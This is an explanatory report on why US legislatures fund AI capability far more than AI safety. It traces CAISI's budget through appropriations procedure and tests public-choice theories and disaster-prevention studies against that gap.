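# Why legislatures fund AI capability more than AI safety

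## How legislatures fund things, and the gap to be explained

Governments pay to make artificial intelligence (AI) more powerful and to keep it from doing harm, and in the United States the sums differ greatly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal office that tests advanced AI systems. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and it received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure as part of its defense request, according to MeriTalk, a government technology trade outlet.

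Congress approved the $10 million in January 2026. The $46 billion is a request that Congress had not granted by the end of November 2026, so the ratio of 4,600 to 1 compares requested money with approved money. It is fairer to compare two requests. The administration asked for $28 million for CAISI in 2027, which lowers the ratio to about 1,600 to 1.

### What counts as capability and what counts as safety

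Capability spending is public money or tax relief that increases what AI systems can do or how many of them exist. It covers chips, data centers, computing and AI programs inside agencies. Safety spending is public money for research, testing and standards meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some purchases don't fit neatly into either definition.

One is the cybersecurity of AI systems themselves. Engineers who stop a thief from copying a powerful model, or a saboteur from tampering with it, prevent harm and also protect the model's commercial and military value, so a government with no interest in safety might still pay them. The case for CAISI's own budget also combines safety with competitiveness. In *NIST Budget Update*, a set of slides, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) justified the $28 million partly by tests for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats,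 and partly by America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

Funding for public computing is also hard to classify as capability or safety spending without looking at the projects it supports. Congress provided $30 million in 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) describes as shared infrastructure that gives researchers and students computing power, datasets and support. A scientist studying why a model deceives its users may need the same machines as a scientist trying to build a better model.

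Even a generous count leaves a large gap. Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement in 2026, including $10 million for CAISI. Adding the whole $55 million to the $30 million for public computing gives $85 million, less than 0.2% of the $46 billion. This total is incomplete because other agencies also fund some safety research.

### From request to appropriation

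No money leaves the US Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit funds and pay bills, usually for one fiscal year (October to September). The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (2020) describes the steps that lead to an appropriation.

The budget process starts in the executive branch. NIST sends a budget request to the Commerce Department, Commerce sends one to the White House budget office, and the president sends a budget to Congress. At each stage, as Gates and Szakal's slides show, officials bring the request into line with the administration's priorities. Officials were already looking ahead to the 2028 request in June 2026, sixteen months before that fiscal year begins, so anyone who wants a larger safety budget has to start early. The president's request does not bind Congress. For the 2026 bill that funds NIST,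 Congress approved $15 billion more than President Trump had proposed, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

In Congress, some committees decide what programs should exist and others decide how much money they get. An authorization is a law that creates a program and permits a level of spending, without providing the money. For example, the text of H.R. 9363 (House Science Committee, 2026) would establish in law a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (CAISI) inside NIST, with funding that FedScoop put at $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. Even if the bill became law, CAISI would get no new money unless the Appropriations Committees provided it, which they would not be obliged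 to do. House and Senate rules expect an authorization before an appropriation, but an appropriation enacted without one has full legal force. Congress has funded CAISI for three years without passing a law to establish it.

A budget resolution, or a substitute when the chambers cannot agree on one, sets a spending ceiling for each chamber's Appropriations Committee. The committee then splits that total among twelve subcommittees. (Budget staff call these the 302(a) and 302(b) allocations, after sections of the 1974 budget act.) The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) shows that NIST shares a subcommittee and a bill with the FBI, the Census Bureau and the national weather and ocean agency. That bill came to $78.0 billion in 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce,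 Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, and CAISI's share was one dollar in 7,800.

Under a fixed ceiling, another $90 million for CAISI has to come from space missions, FBI agents or weather forecasts. A different bill funds missiles and military data centers, so the money cannot come from them unless the full committee redraws the ceilings. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* (2026) also proposes to cut nondefense spending by $73 billion, or 10 percent.

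The act appropriates money to broad accounts. CAISI's sum appears in an explanatory statement, and the act gives effect to that statement "with respect to the allocation of funds" (Congressional Record, 2026). The statement sets a minimum for NIST's AI work ("no less than" $55 million) and a maximum for CAISI's share of that money ("up to" $10 million).

In the same law, appropriators put most of the money they added to NIST's budget into projects that individual members of Congress had requested for particular recipients. NIST's total rose from $1,157.0 million in 2025 to $1,847.1 million in 2026, which ARI welcomed as a major increase. By Gates and Szakal's figures, some $663 million of the 2026 total went to those projects. Without them, the budget rose only to $1,183.9 million, and the money for NIST's own laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

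### What a stopgap does to a small office

When Congress hasn't finished its spending bills by October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, largely at the previous year's levels. Fiscal 2027 began under a stopgap that President Trump signed on September 2, 2026, and that lasts through December 11. By November 30, the House had passed three of the twelve regular bills, the Senate had passed none, and none had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Another stopgap looked likely. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, who expected one lasting until February or March.

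CAISI therefore does not receive the requested $28 million while the stopgap lasts. Stopgaps also usually bar agencies from starting projects that had no funding the year before. The Federation of American Scientists' *Legislative Updates November 2025* (2025) adds that agencies can hardly plan under such a law, and that flat funding amounts to a cut when prices rise. With inflation at 3 percent, a budget held at $10 million buys nearly 6 percent less after two years.

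The freeze also affects large programs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* summary says that the September stopgap bars the Defense Department from starting new programs or raising production rates, with specified exceptions. Programs differ in whether they get such exceptions, which budget staff call anomalies. Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) lists several in the Senate's draft, including food aid for low-income seniors, FBI preparations for the 2028 Olympics and faster money for Navy shipbuilding. Negotiators left out $1 billion for a new class of battleship, so military programs do not always get exceptions. None of the listed exceptions concerned AI testing.

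The freeze explains some of CAISI's flat budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* records that a single continuing resolution covered all twelve appropriations bills for the whole of fiscal 2025, and CAISI's $10 million that year matched the year before. But appropriators could have raised the figure for 2026, when Congress passed a regular bill for NIST by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, and they chose to leave it at $10 million.

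### Two ways around the yearly contest

Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax changes by simple majority, whereas most major bills need 60 votes to end debate. Both chambers must first adopt the same budget resolution, with instructions for particular committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. Those committees write the legislation, and Senate debate on it is limited to 20 hours, so the minority cannot hold it up indefinitely. The Byrd Rule lets senators strike provisions that have no real budgetary purpose. Under that rule, money for an AI testing laboratory could probably stay in a reconciliation bill, but a provision that only required companies to submit their models for testing probably could not.

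Money that Congress provides this way falls outside the annual ceilings and can remain available for years. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Defense Department about $150 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, according to Federal Budget IQ. The department had asked for $113.3 billion by this route, according to its *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*.

The $46 billion for AI infrastructure is part of a second such package, of $350 billion. The White House openly said it chose reconciliation to keep Democrats from demanding nondefense spending in exchange for defense increases. That bargain is one of the few ways growth in the military budget can also raise funding for civilian offices. CAISI is a civilian office, so it stands to lose from reconciliation even when nobody in the negotiation has considered it.

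The route is unreliable, however, because it requires the majority party to stay united in both chambers. House appropriators called the administration's plan "risky and uncoordinated", MeriTalk reported. In mid-November the president was still urging Senate leaders to use reconciliation for the $350 billion, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. Senate Republicans had meanwhile become open to working with Democrats on defense money instead, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*.

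Tax expenditures are a less visible way to avoid the yearly contest. A tax expenditure is revenue that a government gives up through a credit or exemption. Suppose a law lets companies subtract 25 percent of the cost of a new chip factory from their tax bill. A company that builds a $10 billion factory then owes $2.5 billion less in tax. The effect on the budget is the same as a $2.5 billion grant, but no appropriations subcommittee has to fit it under a ceiling. Unless the law caps the credit, its total cost depends on how many factories companies build. Congress can also include the credit in a reconciliation bill, since the procedure covers taxes as well as spending.

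The important difference between annual appropriations and tax credits is what happens when legislators do nothing. An annual appropriation runs out, so its supporters must assemble a majority again the next year or accept last year's figure in a stopgap. A tax credit continues unless its opponents assemble a majority to end it, although some credits have an expiry date and must be renewed. A small safety office therefore needs supporters in Congress every year, while the beneficiaries of a tax credit need them mainly to pass it, and afterwards only to defend it.

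### Where the government writes the budget

This account depends on the American separation of powers. In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's or Canada's, ministers write the budget and normally have a majority in the chamber that votes on it. Ordinary members cannot propose more spending on their own initiative, and a government that lost the budget vote would usually fall. Amendments of the kind Obernolte offered and withdrew are therefore almost unknown there. Departments and the finance ministry settle the choice between capability and safety before the vote, mostly in private.

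A prime minister who wants a safety institute can fund one quickly, without persuading a dozen subcommittees, and a successor who loses interest can shrink it just as easily. The European Union falls between the American and parliamentary systems. Its executive proposes the annual budget, but the member governments and the European Parliament both amend it, within limits fixed for seven years at a time. If the same gap between capability and safety spending appears under all these systems, American budget procedure cannot be its main cause.

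### Four proposed causes and a rival

One proposed cause is that capability spending brings concentrated benefits. A chip maker or data center builder gains enough to pay for its own campaign, but the benefits of safer AI are so diffuse that hardly anyone has reason to campaign for it. Another is jobs, because a legislator can claim credit with voters for a factory in the district. A third is national-security legibility, meaning that a purchase is easy to justify when there is a named adversary, a countable product and an existing defense account. The last is that reducing catastrophic risk lacks a constituency, a group organized enough to reward or punish legislators over it.

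The appropriators promoted the 2026 bill that funds CAISI in terms that fit the explanations from jobs and security. Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee, highlighted regional innovation that would "create jobs and attract private investment nationwide". Her House counterpart, Tom Cole, spoke of countering China's investments in research. The claim about a missing constituency needs qualifying, because some constituency exists. In April 2026 ARI (2026) and 25 other organizations, among them universities, think tanks and the software company Workday, wrote to House appropriators asking for more money for NIST and CAISI. They mentioned the risks of AI but based much of their case on American innovation and competitiveness, presumably because they judged that appropriators would respond to that argument.

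The main rival view is that the gap simply reflects what things cost. Data centers require expensive buildings and chips, while testing needs a modest number of skilled people and some computing time. This view has considerable merit. Even at Obernolte's $100 million, CAISI would cost less than 0.25% of the infrastructure request. Difficulty hiring may also limit how much CAISI could usefully spend. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee that government struggles to recruit people who can earn far more in the private sector, although he also said that CAISI could use more resources, partly to hire them.

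The office is so cheap that cost does not explain why it should receive a tenth of what its bill's sponsor thinks it needs. That shortfall is better evidence of neglect than the ratio of 4,600 to 1, but it rests on one legislator's estimate, which he called uncertain. By the same measure, the AI infrastructure plan had done worse, because none of its $46 billion had been enacted by the end of November 2026. A fair test of the four causes has to look mainly at money and tax relief that legislatures have already granted.

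## 1965 to 2004: theories of why organized beneficiaries win

By 2004 economists and political scientists had several explanations for why organized groups get more from legislatures than the general public does. They studied tariffs, dams, farm lobbies and air pollution, and rarely considered AI. Their explanations often lead to the same outcome for different reasons, so the details matter for testing them on chips and safety research.

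### Why five firms lobby and 330 million people don't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson disputed the assumption, then held by most scholars of politics, that people with a common interest will act together to further it. He was concerned with collective goods, which are benefits that reach every member of a group whether or not that member helped pay for them. For example, a tariff on imported steel raises the price that every domestic steel maker can charge, including those that did not lobby for it.

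Suppose five chip firms would each gain $1 billion from a subsidy, and a $1 million campaign would raise its chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign would be worth $10 million on average to each firm, so any one of them would pay for all of it, even if the other four gave nothing.

Suppose a different measure would fund safety research worth $50 billion to 330 million people, or about $150 each. The same $1 million campaign would be worth about $1.50 to each person, so nobody pays for it, even though its total expected value is $500 million, ten times the $50 million at stake for the chip firms.

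If everyone shared the cost, each person would owe a third of a cent. But one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, and anyone who doesn't pay still benefits from the research if the others do.

Olson put the condition for one member to pay alone in a short inequality:

F > C/V

Here V is the group's total gain, F is the fraction of it that one member receives, and C is the cost of the campaign. Each chip firm receives one fifth of its group's gain, and the campaign costs one fiftieth of that gain. For safety research, the campaign costs one five-hundredth of the total gain, but each person receives only one 330-millionth of it. Only someone who stood to gain more than $100 million from the research would pay for the campaign alone.

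Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. Groups in between, whose members can watch one another but would not pay the full cost alone, may or may not organize.

Even privileged groups lobby less than their members' shared interest would justify. A single chip firm will pay for another $1 million campaign only if it raises the measure's chances of passing by at least 0.1 percentage points, although a gain of 0.02 points would be enough to cover the cost for the five firms together. Olson therefore expected small groups to spend too little on their common cause, and their largest member to pay more than its share.

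Olson tested the argument on labor unions, farm organizations, professional associations and business. Industry lobbies fit his account of small groups. Of 421 American trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But he did not think business as a whole had unusual power, because the business community is a large latent group. Particular industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business in general failed to stop social-welfare laws and progressive taxation. Olson's argument therefore explains a tax credit for chip makers better than it explains a general turn in government priorities toward AI.

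### How large groups organize anyway

Olson's prediction for large groups became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to Elinor Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000). Taken literally, the thesis is wrong. In the laboratory experiments Ostrom reviewed, people who could have kept all their money typically put around half of it into a common pool at first, although they gave less in later rounds. The number of public-interest groups in Washington also more than doubled between 1981 and 2006, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text on interest groups. They still made up only 4 percent of the nearly 14,000 organized interests it counted in 2006, compared with 36 percent for corporations.

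Olson acknowledged that a latent group can organize if it has "selective incentives", meaning rewards only for individuals who contribute or penalties only for those who don't. A union can require dues, and a farm lobby can sell cheap insurance to its members. A government program can also help create its own constituency. After Congress agreed in 1914 to help pay for county agents who taught farmers better methods, many states refused to fund an agent until local farmers had formed an association. Those associations grew into the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farm lobby in the country.

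Jack Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, found a simpler way around the problem. He surveyed national membership associations about how they had started and found that most of the citizen groups had begun with money from outside patrons, such as foundations, wealthy individuals and government agencies. A patron who cares enough about safety research can pay the $1 million without having to collect a third of a cent from each person. On this view, the number of citizen groups depends heavily on how many patrons there are and what they care about.

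Walker's finding is stronger evidence against the claim that diffuse interests never organize than against the claim that they lack a constituency. A foundation can pay for analysts and an office near the Capitol, but it can't supply voters in 435 House districts.

Olson also noted an exception in a footnote on utopian movements. If people expect an incalculably large benefit, even a tiny share of it may be worth more to them than what they contribute. Someone who thinks safety research might decide whether humanity survives would value it at far more than $150. Olson doubted that this was the best way to think about such movements, but it suggests why the people who campaign against catastrophic risks may be few and unusually committed.

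### What a legislator can take credit for

Legislators want some projects whether or not anyone lobbies for them. In *Congress* (1974), David Mayhew assumed that members of Congress want above all to win reelection, and worked out how they would behave as a result. A main activity he identified was credit claiming, which means trying to make voters believe that one has personally brought about a benefit.

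Each member of Congress is one of 535, so it is hard for any of them to claim credit for what the government does as a whole. Hardly anyone believes a member who says "I am responsible for passing a bill to curb inflation." So members look for what Mayhew called particularized benefits. These go to a specific person, group or place, on a scale small enough that one member could plausibly be the source, and the member appears to have helped decide who gets them. A dam is the standard example. Voters expect a member to be able to get one, and Mayhew thought a member might receive credit even for a dam he had nothing to do with.

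*Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, stresses that legislators must publicize their work to benefit from it. A legislator can announce a chip factory's groundbreaking and the number of jobs it will bring. A large laboratory for testing AI models could offer some of the same opportunities if it were in the legislator's district, but the safety it produced, like low inflation, would not be specific to that district.

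Mayhew made an exception for specialists. A member who amends a bill in committee can claim credit with the few people who follow that committee, such as interest groups and reporters. Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill on CAISI, is in this position. Mayhew also described "position taking", in which a member gains from making an agreeable statement even if nothing comes of it. A legislator can therefore please voters who worry about AI by giving speeches about its dangers, without obtaining any money for safety.

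### Ten districts, ten projects

Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen (1981), in *The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs*, worked out how large a local project will be when the whole country pays for it. Let x be the size of the project, b(x) its benefit to the district and c(x) its cost. Nobody outside the district gains from it. The efficient size is then the one at which one more unit adds as much benefit as cost:

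b′(x) = c′(x)

The prime marks stand for the benefit and cost of that additional unit. A district that paid the full cost would choose this size. But taxpayers in n equal districts share the cost, so the district pays only 1/n of it. Its representative wants to make b(x) − c(x)/n as large as possible, and does so where

b′(x) = c′(x)/n

With ten districts, the representative wants the project to grow until the last dollar spent on it brings only ten cents of benefit.

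Suppose b(x) = a ln x, so that each doubling of the project adds the same benefit, and c(x) = x. Then b′(x) = a/x and c′(x) = 1, so the efficient size is x = a, and the representative chooses x = na.

Let a be $10 million and n be 10. The efficient project costs $10 million and yields about $23 million in benefits. The representative asks for a $100 million project, which yields about $46 million. That looks like a good deal to the district, which pays only $10 million of the cost. But if all ten representatives do the same, each district pays $10 million toward each of ten projects, or $100 million in total, and gets about $46 million in benefits.

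In the example, every district would be better off with no projects at all, so representatives who voted once on the whole package should reject it. The overspending depends on a custom of accepting one another's projects at whatever size each member requests. Congress has had customs roughly like this, and one of them seems to have produced the $663 million in NIST's 2026 budget for projects requested by individual members.

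In the 1981 model, wages and construction contracts are costs to taxpayers, but a representative counts the part spent in their district as a political benefit, because local workers and firms welcome it. A legislator may therefore prefer a more expensive way of building something if the extra money is spent in their district.

### When a shared benefit loses

It is tempting to conclude that legislatures will always spend too little on goods that everyone shares, but the model doesn't imply this. Suppose safety research brings the country a benefit G(x), and every district gets 1/n of it. Every district also pays 1/n of the cost. A representative then wants to maximize G(x)/n − c(x)/n, and the n drops out:

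G′(x) = c′(x)

This is the efficient level, and every representative wants the same amount. Olson's problem arises with voluntary contributions, but taxes are compulsory. *Efficiency, Welfare and Political Competition*, a working paper on politicians who compete for votes, similarly shows that under its assumptions they supply shared goods such as clean air and defense efficiently. A benefit can therefore win funding even when it is spread across many people.

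It can lose under a fixed ceiling, because the money then comes from other programs and taxes stay the same. Imagine a representative who can steer the last dollar under the ceiling. Spent at home, it brings the district b′. Spent on the shared good, it brings the district G′/n. The representative will choose the shared good only if

G′ > n × b′

If a project in a legislator's home district returns $1.20 on the dollar, safety research must return more than $12 on the dollar nationwide to be funded instead when there are ten districts, and more than $522 when there are 435.

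No member of Congress has quite this power, and members have good reason to bargain. Suppose safety research returns $5 on the dollar. If each of ten representatives gives up one dollar of local spending, the country gains $50, and every district gets $5 in exchange for $1.20. But each representative would do better still by breaking the bargain while the other nine kept it, so someone, such as a committee chair or party leader, has to enforce it. If the lack of an enforcer is why safety spending is low in the United States, it should be higher in countries where a finance ministry settles the budget.

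A legislature funds even less of the shared good when some of the benefit goes abroad. If it cares only about its own country, it counts only the fraction s of the benefit that stays there, and chooses the level x at which s × G′(x) = c′(x). With G(x) = A ln x and c(x) = x, it funds sA, while the efficient amount for the world is A. If a quarter of the benefit stays at home, it funds a quarter of the efficient amount. Under the ceiling, the same share raises the return that safety research needs from $12 to $48.

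Olson made the general point about benefits abroad in a 1971 appendix. In their work on alliances, he and Richard Zeckhauser argued that the largest member usually carries a disproportionate share of the burden because it gains the most from the common good. By that reasoning, the United States would spend more on AI safety relative to its size than its smaller allies, and they would be content to let it.

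### Wilson's four kinds of politics

Olson and the 1981 model are mostly about who gains. In the closing chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the Harvard political scientist James Q. Wilson also considered who bears the costs, sorting policies by whether few or many people receive the benefits and whether few or many bear the costs. DeLong's review of the book for lawyers, *Models of Regulation* (1982), lists the four kinds of politics that result. The older example in each cell below comes from a Stanford GSB teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the AI examples are this report's additions.

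| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit a little |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics: telecommunications; a rule that AI developers must pay publishers for their text | Entrepreneurial politics: closing tax loopholes; AI safety regulation |
| **Many people pay a little** | Client politics: river and harbor projects; chip subsidies | Majoritarian politics: welfare increases; AI safety research |

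Chip subsidies belong with the river and harbor projects. The recipients have strong reason to lobby, and taxpayers hardly notice the cost. Safety regulation is in the opposite cell, because a few developers would pay for precautions that protect everyone. R. Shep Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes the same pattern in pollution control, where Olson's logic suggests that citizens who want clean air will be underrepresented, while the companies that have to clean up are already organized. Yet Congress passed strong clean-air laws. Wilson's word "entrepreneurial" refers to the politicians and campaigners who rouse an unorganized public, usually after a scandal or disaster.

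Unlike safety regulation, safety research has no natural opponents. An AI company that would fight mandatory testing has little reason to fight a larger testing budget, and may welcome one. Wilson's table therefore gives much more reason to expect indifference toward safety research than opposition to it. Opposition is more likely under a spending ceiling, because the money then comes from other programs, whose supporters will notice the loss. The researchers who would receive the grants are also a concentrated group, though a small one compared with the chip industry.

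Gustavsson (1980) points out in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that the classification applies to a change in policy, so the same program can move from one cell to another. Creating a tax credit for chip factories is client politics. Repealing it would hurt a few firms badly and help taxpayers slightly, which puts repeal in the entrepreneurial cell and is a large part of why such credits last.

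The table faces two serious objections. First, the legal scholar Peter Schuck, whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens in the common case where nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. Safety research is such a case, since experts disagree about how large the danger is and whether research would reduce it. Second, legislators decide who benefits when they write the law, so concentration is partly a result of politics and not just a cause. For this reason, *Assessing the Lay of the Land* replaces Wilson's question with a more direct one: which side has an organization? It gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who cannot organize because they do not yet know who they are. Future victims of an AI disaster cannot organize for the same reason.

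### What voters can trace, and what they watch

Legislators sometimes serve people who have no lobby. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) attributes this to legislators' fear of what might happen at the next election. Some voters follow an issue and know what they want. Others pay no attention, so a legislator has to guess what they would want if they heard about a vote, and how likely somebody is to tell them. An election opponent may well do so in campaign advertisements.

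Arnold argues that voters can hold a member of Congress responsible for an effect only if they can trace it to the member. They need to see the effect, connect it with something the government did, and find a visible contribution by the member, such as a recorded vote. A new chip factory easily meets these conditions. Voters cannot see a disaster that safety research prevented. They would see one that did happen, but would then have to connect it with money missing from a budget years earlier. They would also find no separate vote on CAISI's funding in 2026, because members voted on the bill as a whole.

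Arnold also showed how coalition leaders use this. They put a risky provision into an omnibus bill, or choose a procedure that hides who supported it, so that voters can't trace its effects to individual members. He thought these methods were essential to the tax reform of the 1980s, which closed loopholes that powerful groups wanted to keep. A leader who wanted $100 million for CAISI could likewise put it in a large bill where few members would feel any need to object. When traceability is poor, such leaders make the decision, and few voters will know whether they made it well.

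Susanne Lohmann's *An Information Rationale for the Power of Special Interests* (1998) reached a related conclusion without relying on campaign money or foolish voters. Suppose an incumbent can work for a small group or for the general public. Each member of the small group has much at stake and therefore watches what the incumbent does. Members of the public leave the watching to one another, for the reasons Olson gave. Work for the small group wins votes more reliably because its members notice it. An incumbent who wants to win will therefore favor the small group, even if voters fully understand that incumbents behave this way.

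Lohmann's argument may also explain why a government would create a safety office and then give it little money. Anyone can see that the office exists, but it is much harder to see whether it has enough engineers to test a model properly. An incumbent therefore gets most of the credit from founding the office and little from funding it.

### Competition between groups

In *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983), Gary Becker gave the most optimistic reply to these theories. He argued that the taxpayers who fund a subsidy can apply pressure too, and that they should resist it harder the more wasteful it is. If a dollar of subsidy costs taxpayers $1.50, because the tax also discourages work and investment, they have more reason to fight it than if it cost them $1.10. Waste also leaves the recipients with less to gain and so less reason to lobby. Competition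 between the two sides therefore favors policies that do more good than harm.

If Becker is right, a safety program that brings large benefits at little cost should meet weak resistance, and a neglected program may be less valuable than its supporters believe. But his mechanism works only if both sides are somewhat organized and know what is at stake. Becker noted that successful groups tend to be small compared with the groups that pay for them, because each taxpayer then loses little. In his model, policy depends on how much pressure each group applies, and future victims of an AI accident apply none, however much the research would be worth to them.

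### Posner on rare disasters

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote widely on law and economics, applied this kind of reasoning to the worst cases in *Catastrophe* (2004). He discussed asteroid impacts, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and particle accelerator accidents, and gave some attention to machines more intelligent than people. He thought governments were spending far too little on several of these dangers. NASA, for instance, was spending only a few million dollars a year on the search for dangerous asteroids.

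Part of his explanation was that elected officials have short horizons. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so a program that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth up to $1 billion a year. The chance of the disaster is nearly 10 percent over a century but about 0.6 percent over a senator's six-year term. Many senators serve for decades, but they still face the voters every six years. A senator who ignores the danger will almost certainly finish the term without a disaster, while one who pays for prevention has to find the money now and will probably have no visible benefit to show voters.

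Posner gave other reasons. People are bad at thinking about very small probabilities, especially of disasters that have never happened, and few politicians or voters know much science. Many of those who would benefit from prevention live in other countries or have not been born.

These reasons cannot be sufficient, because governments spend heavily to prevent some unlikely disasters. The United States has paid for decades to deter a nuclear war that has never happened. That danger has a named adversary, and the money buys missiles and submarines from companies with workers in many districts. Regulators can also be very cautious when they expect to be blamed. According to DeLong's account of Wilson's book, officials at the Food and Drug Administration feared approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, much more than they feared the deaths of patients waiting for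 a drug not yet approved.

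## 1991 to 2019: what studies of disasters, diseases and research grants found

Between 1991 and 2019, economists and political scientists tested parts of these theories on federal spending, though none of them measured spending on AI. Their findings can show that a proposed cause has shaped other parts of the American budget, but not how much of the gap between AI capability and safety funding it explains.

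Posner's claim that prevention brings politicians no visible benefit is hard to test on catastrophes that have never happened. Floods, storms and earthquakes are easier to study because they strike somewhere in the country every year, and the government spends money both before and after them.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results in more than 3,000 US counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief from preparedness. Relief goes mostly to people who have lost something in a disaster, such as farmers whose crops failed. Preparedness pays in advance for things like flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning. They compared each county with itself over time and controlled for national swings, the damage the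 county had suffered and how it had voted previously.

The president's party gained votes where relief money went. Their estimate, in percentage points, was

change in vote share = 0.454 × change in ln(relief per person + 1)

Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person would therefore bring the party 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 percentage points. Across the country, one additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.07, far below the 0.454 for relief.

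Federal spending moved in the direction that voters rewarded:

| Election | Relief per person, previous three years | Preparedness per person, previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

These figures exclude firefighting grants, most of which were related to terrorism. Including them raises preparedness spending before the 2004 election to $3.55, still about a twentieth of relief spending.

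Healy and Malhotra also estimated that counties that received 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles had 0.105 percent less damage in the next one. Damage across the country averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million. One percent of preparedness spending over two cycles was $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented $7.37 of damage. Flood barriers also keep working after the next election, and counting all the later savings, with a discount for interest and wear, brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

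That $15 has become a standard figure, but it is imprecise. The 95 percent margin of error around the $7.37 runs from about $1.60 to $13, so the average project paid for itself even at the low end. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund. If officials chose the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less.

Healy and Malhotra could rule out two explanations for why voters ignored such a good investment. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes, so the problem was not that voters were crediting the wrong president. Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so short memories were not the reason. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. This supports the explanation from concentrated benefits.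 Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, however, so the finding doesn't settle whether voters would also reward preparedness spending paid that way.

The study covers presidents, which is its main weakness as evidence about legislatures. Healy and Malhotra tried the same method on Senate elections and again found that preparedness had an effect near zero, but the estimates were too imprecise for a firm conclusion.

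A large disaster can change voters' priorities for a time. Experts described California's Central Valley levees as a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action followed only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. New Orleans shows how such efforts can fade. Hurricane Betsy struck the city in 1965 and led to a federal program of better levees, due for completion in 1978. Completion was delayed to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck. Alarm over an AI incident might similarly win money for safety research, but it might fade too soon to sustain that funding.

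### Suspicious voters or uninformed ones

Healy and Malhotra called these voters myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which fully rational voters produce much the same result. These voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than voters would benefit from, yet they reelect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. This happens because voters don't know politicians' motives.

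A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 percent of politicians are honest and 20 percent want to steer contracts to their friends. An honest incumbent proposes a large flood project only if the danger justifies it, which happens in one term out of ten. A corrupt incumbent proposes one regardless. Voters cannot judge the danger for themselves, so when they see a project, the probability that the incumbent is corrupt is

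0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

A challenger has only a 0.2 chance of being corrupt, so voters do better to replace the incumbent. An honest incumbent who foresees this will drop the project even when the danger is real. A corrupt incumbent who wants another term will also drop it. Since both behave alike, voters learn nothing from the missing project and have no reason to prefer the challenger. They reelect the incumbent even though they know they are getting too little protection. Relief raises less suspicion because anyone can see the flood damage.

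AI safety research could easily face the same suspicion, because most voters can't judge how large the danger is and the money would go to specialists who say it is large.

However, there is good evidence that voters like prevention when they hear about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69 percent said the government should put prevention first and 20 percent said relief. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to spend more on either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention won the governor 3.3 times as much additional support as spending on relief. Respondents did not consider the danger of misspent money a particularly strong reason to prefer relief, which counts against the suspicion in the example above.

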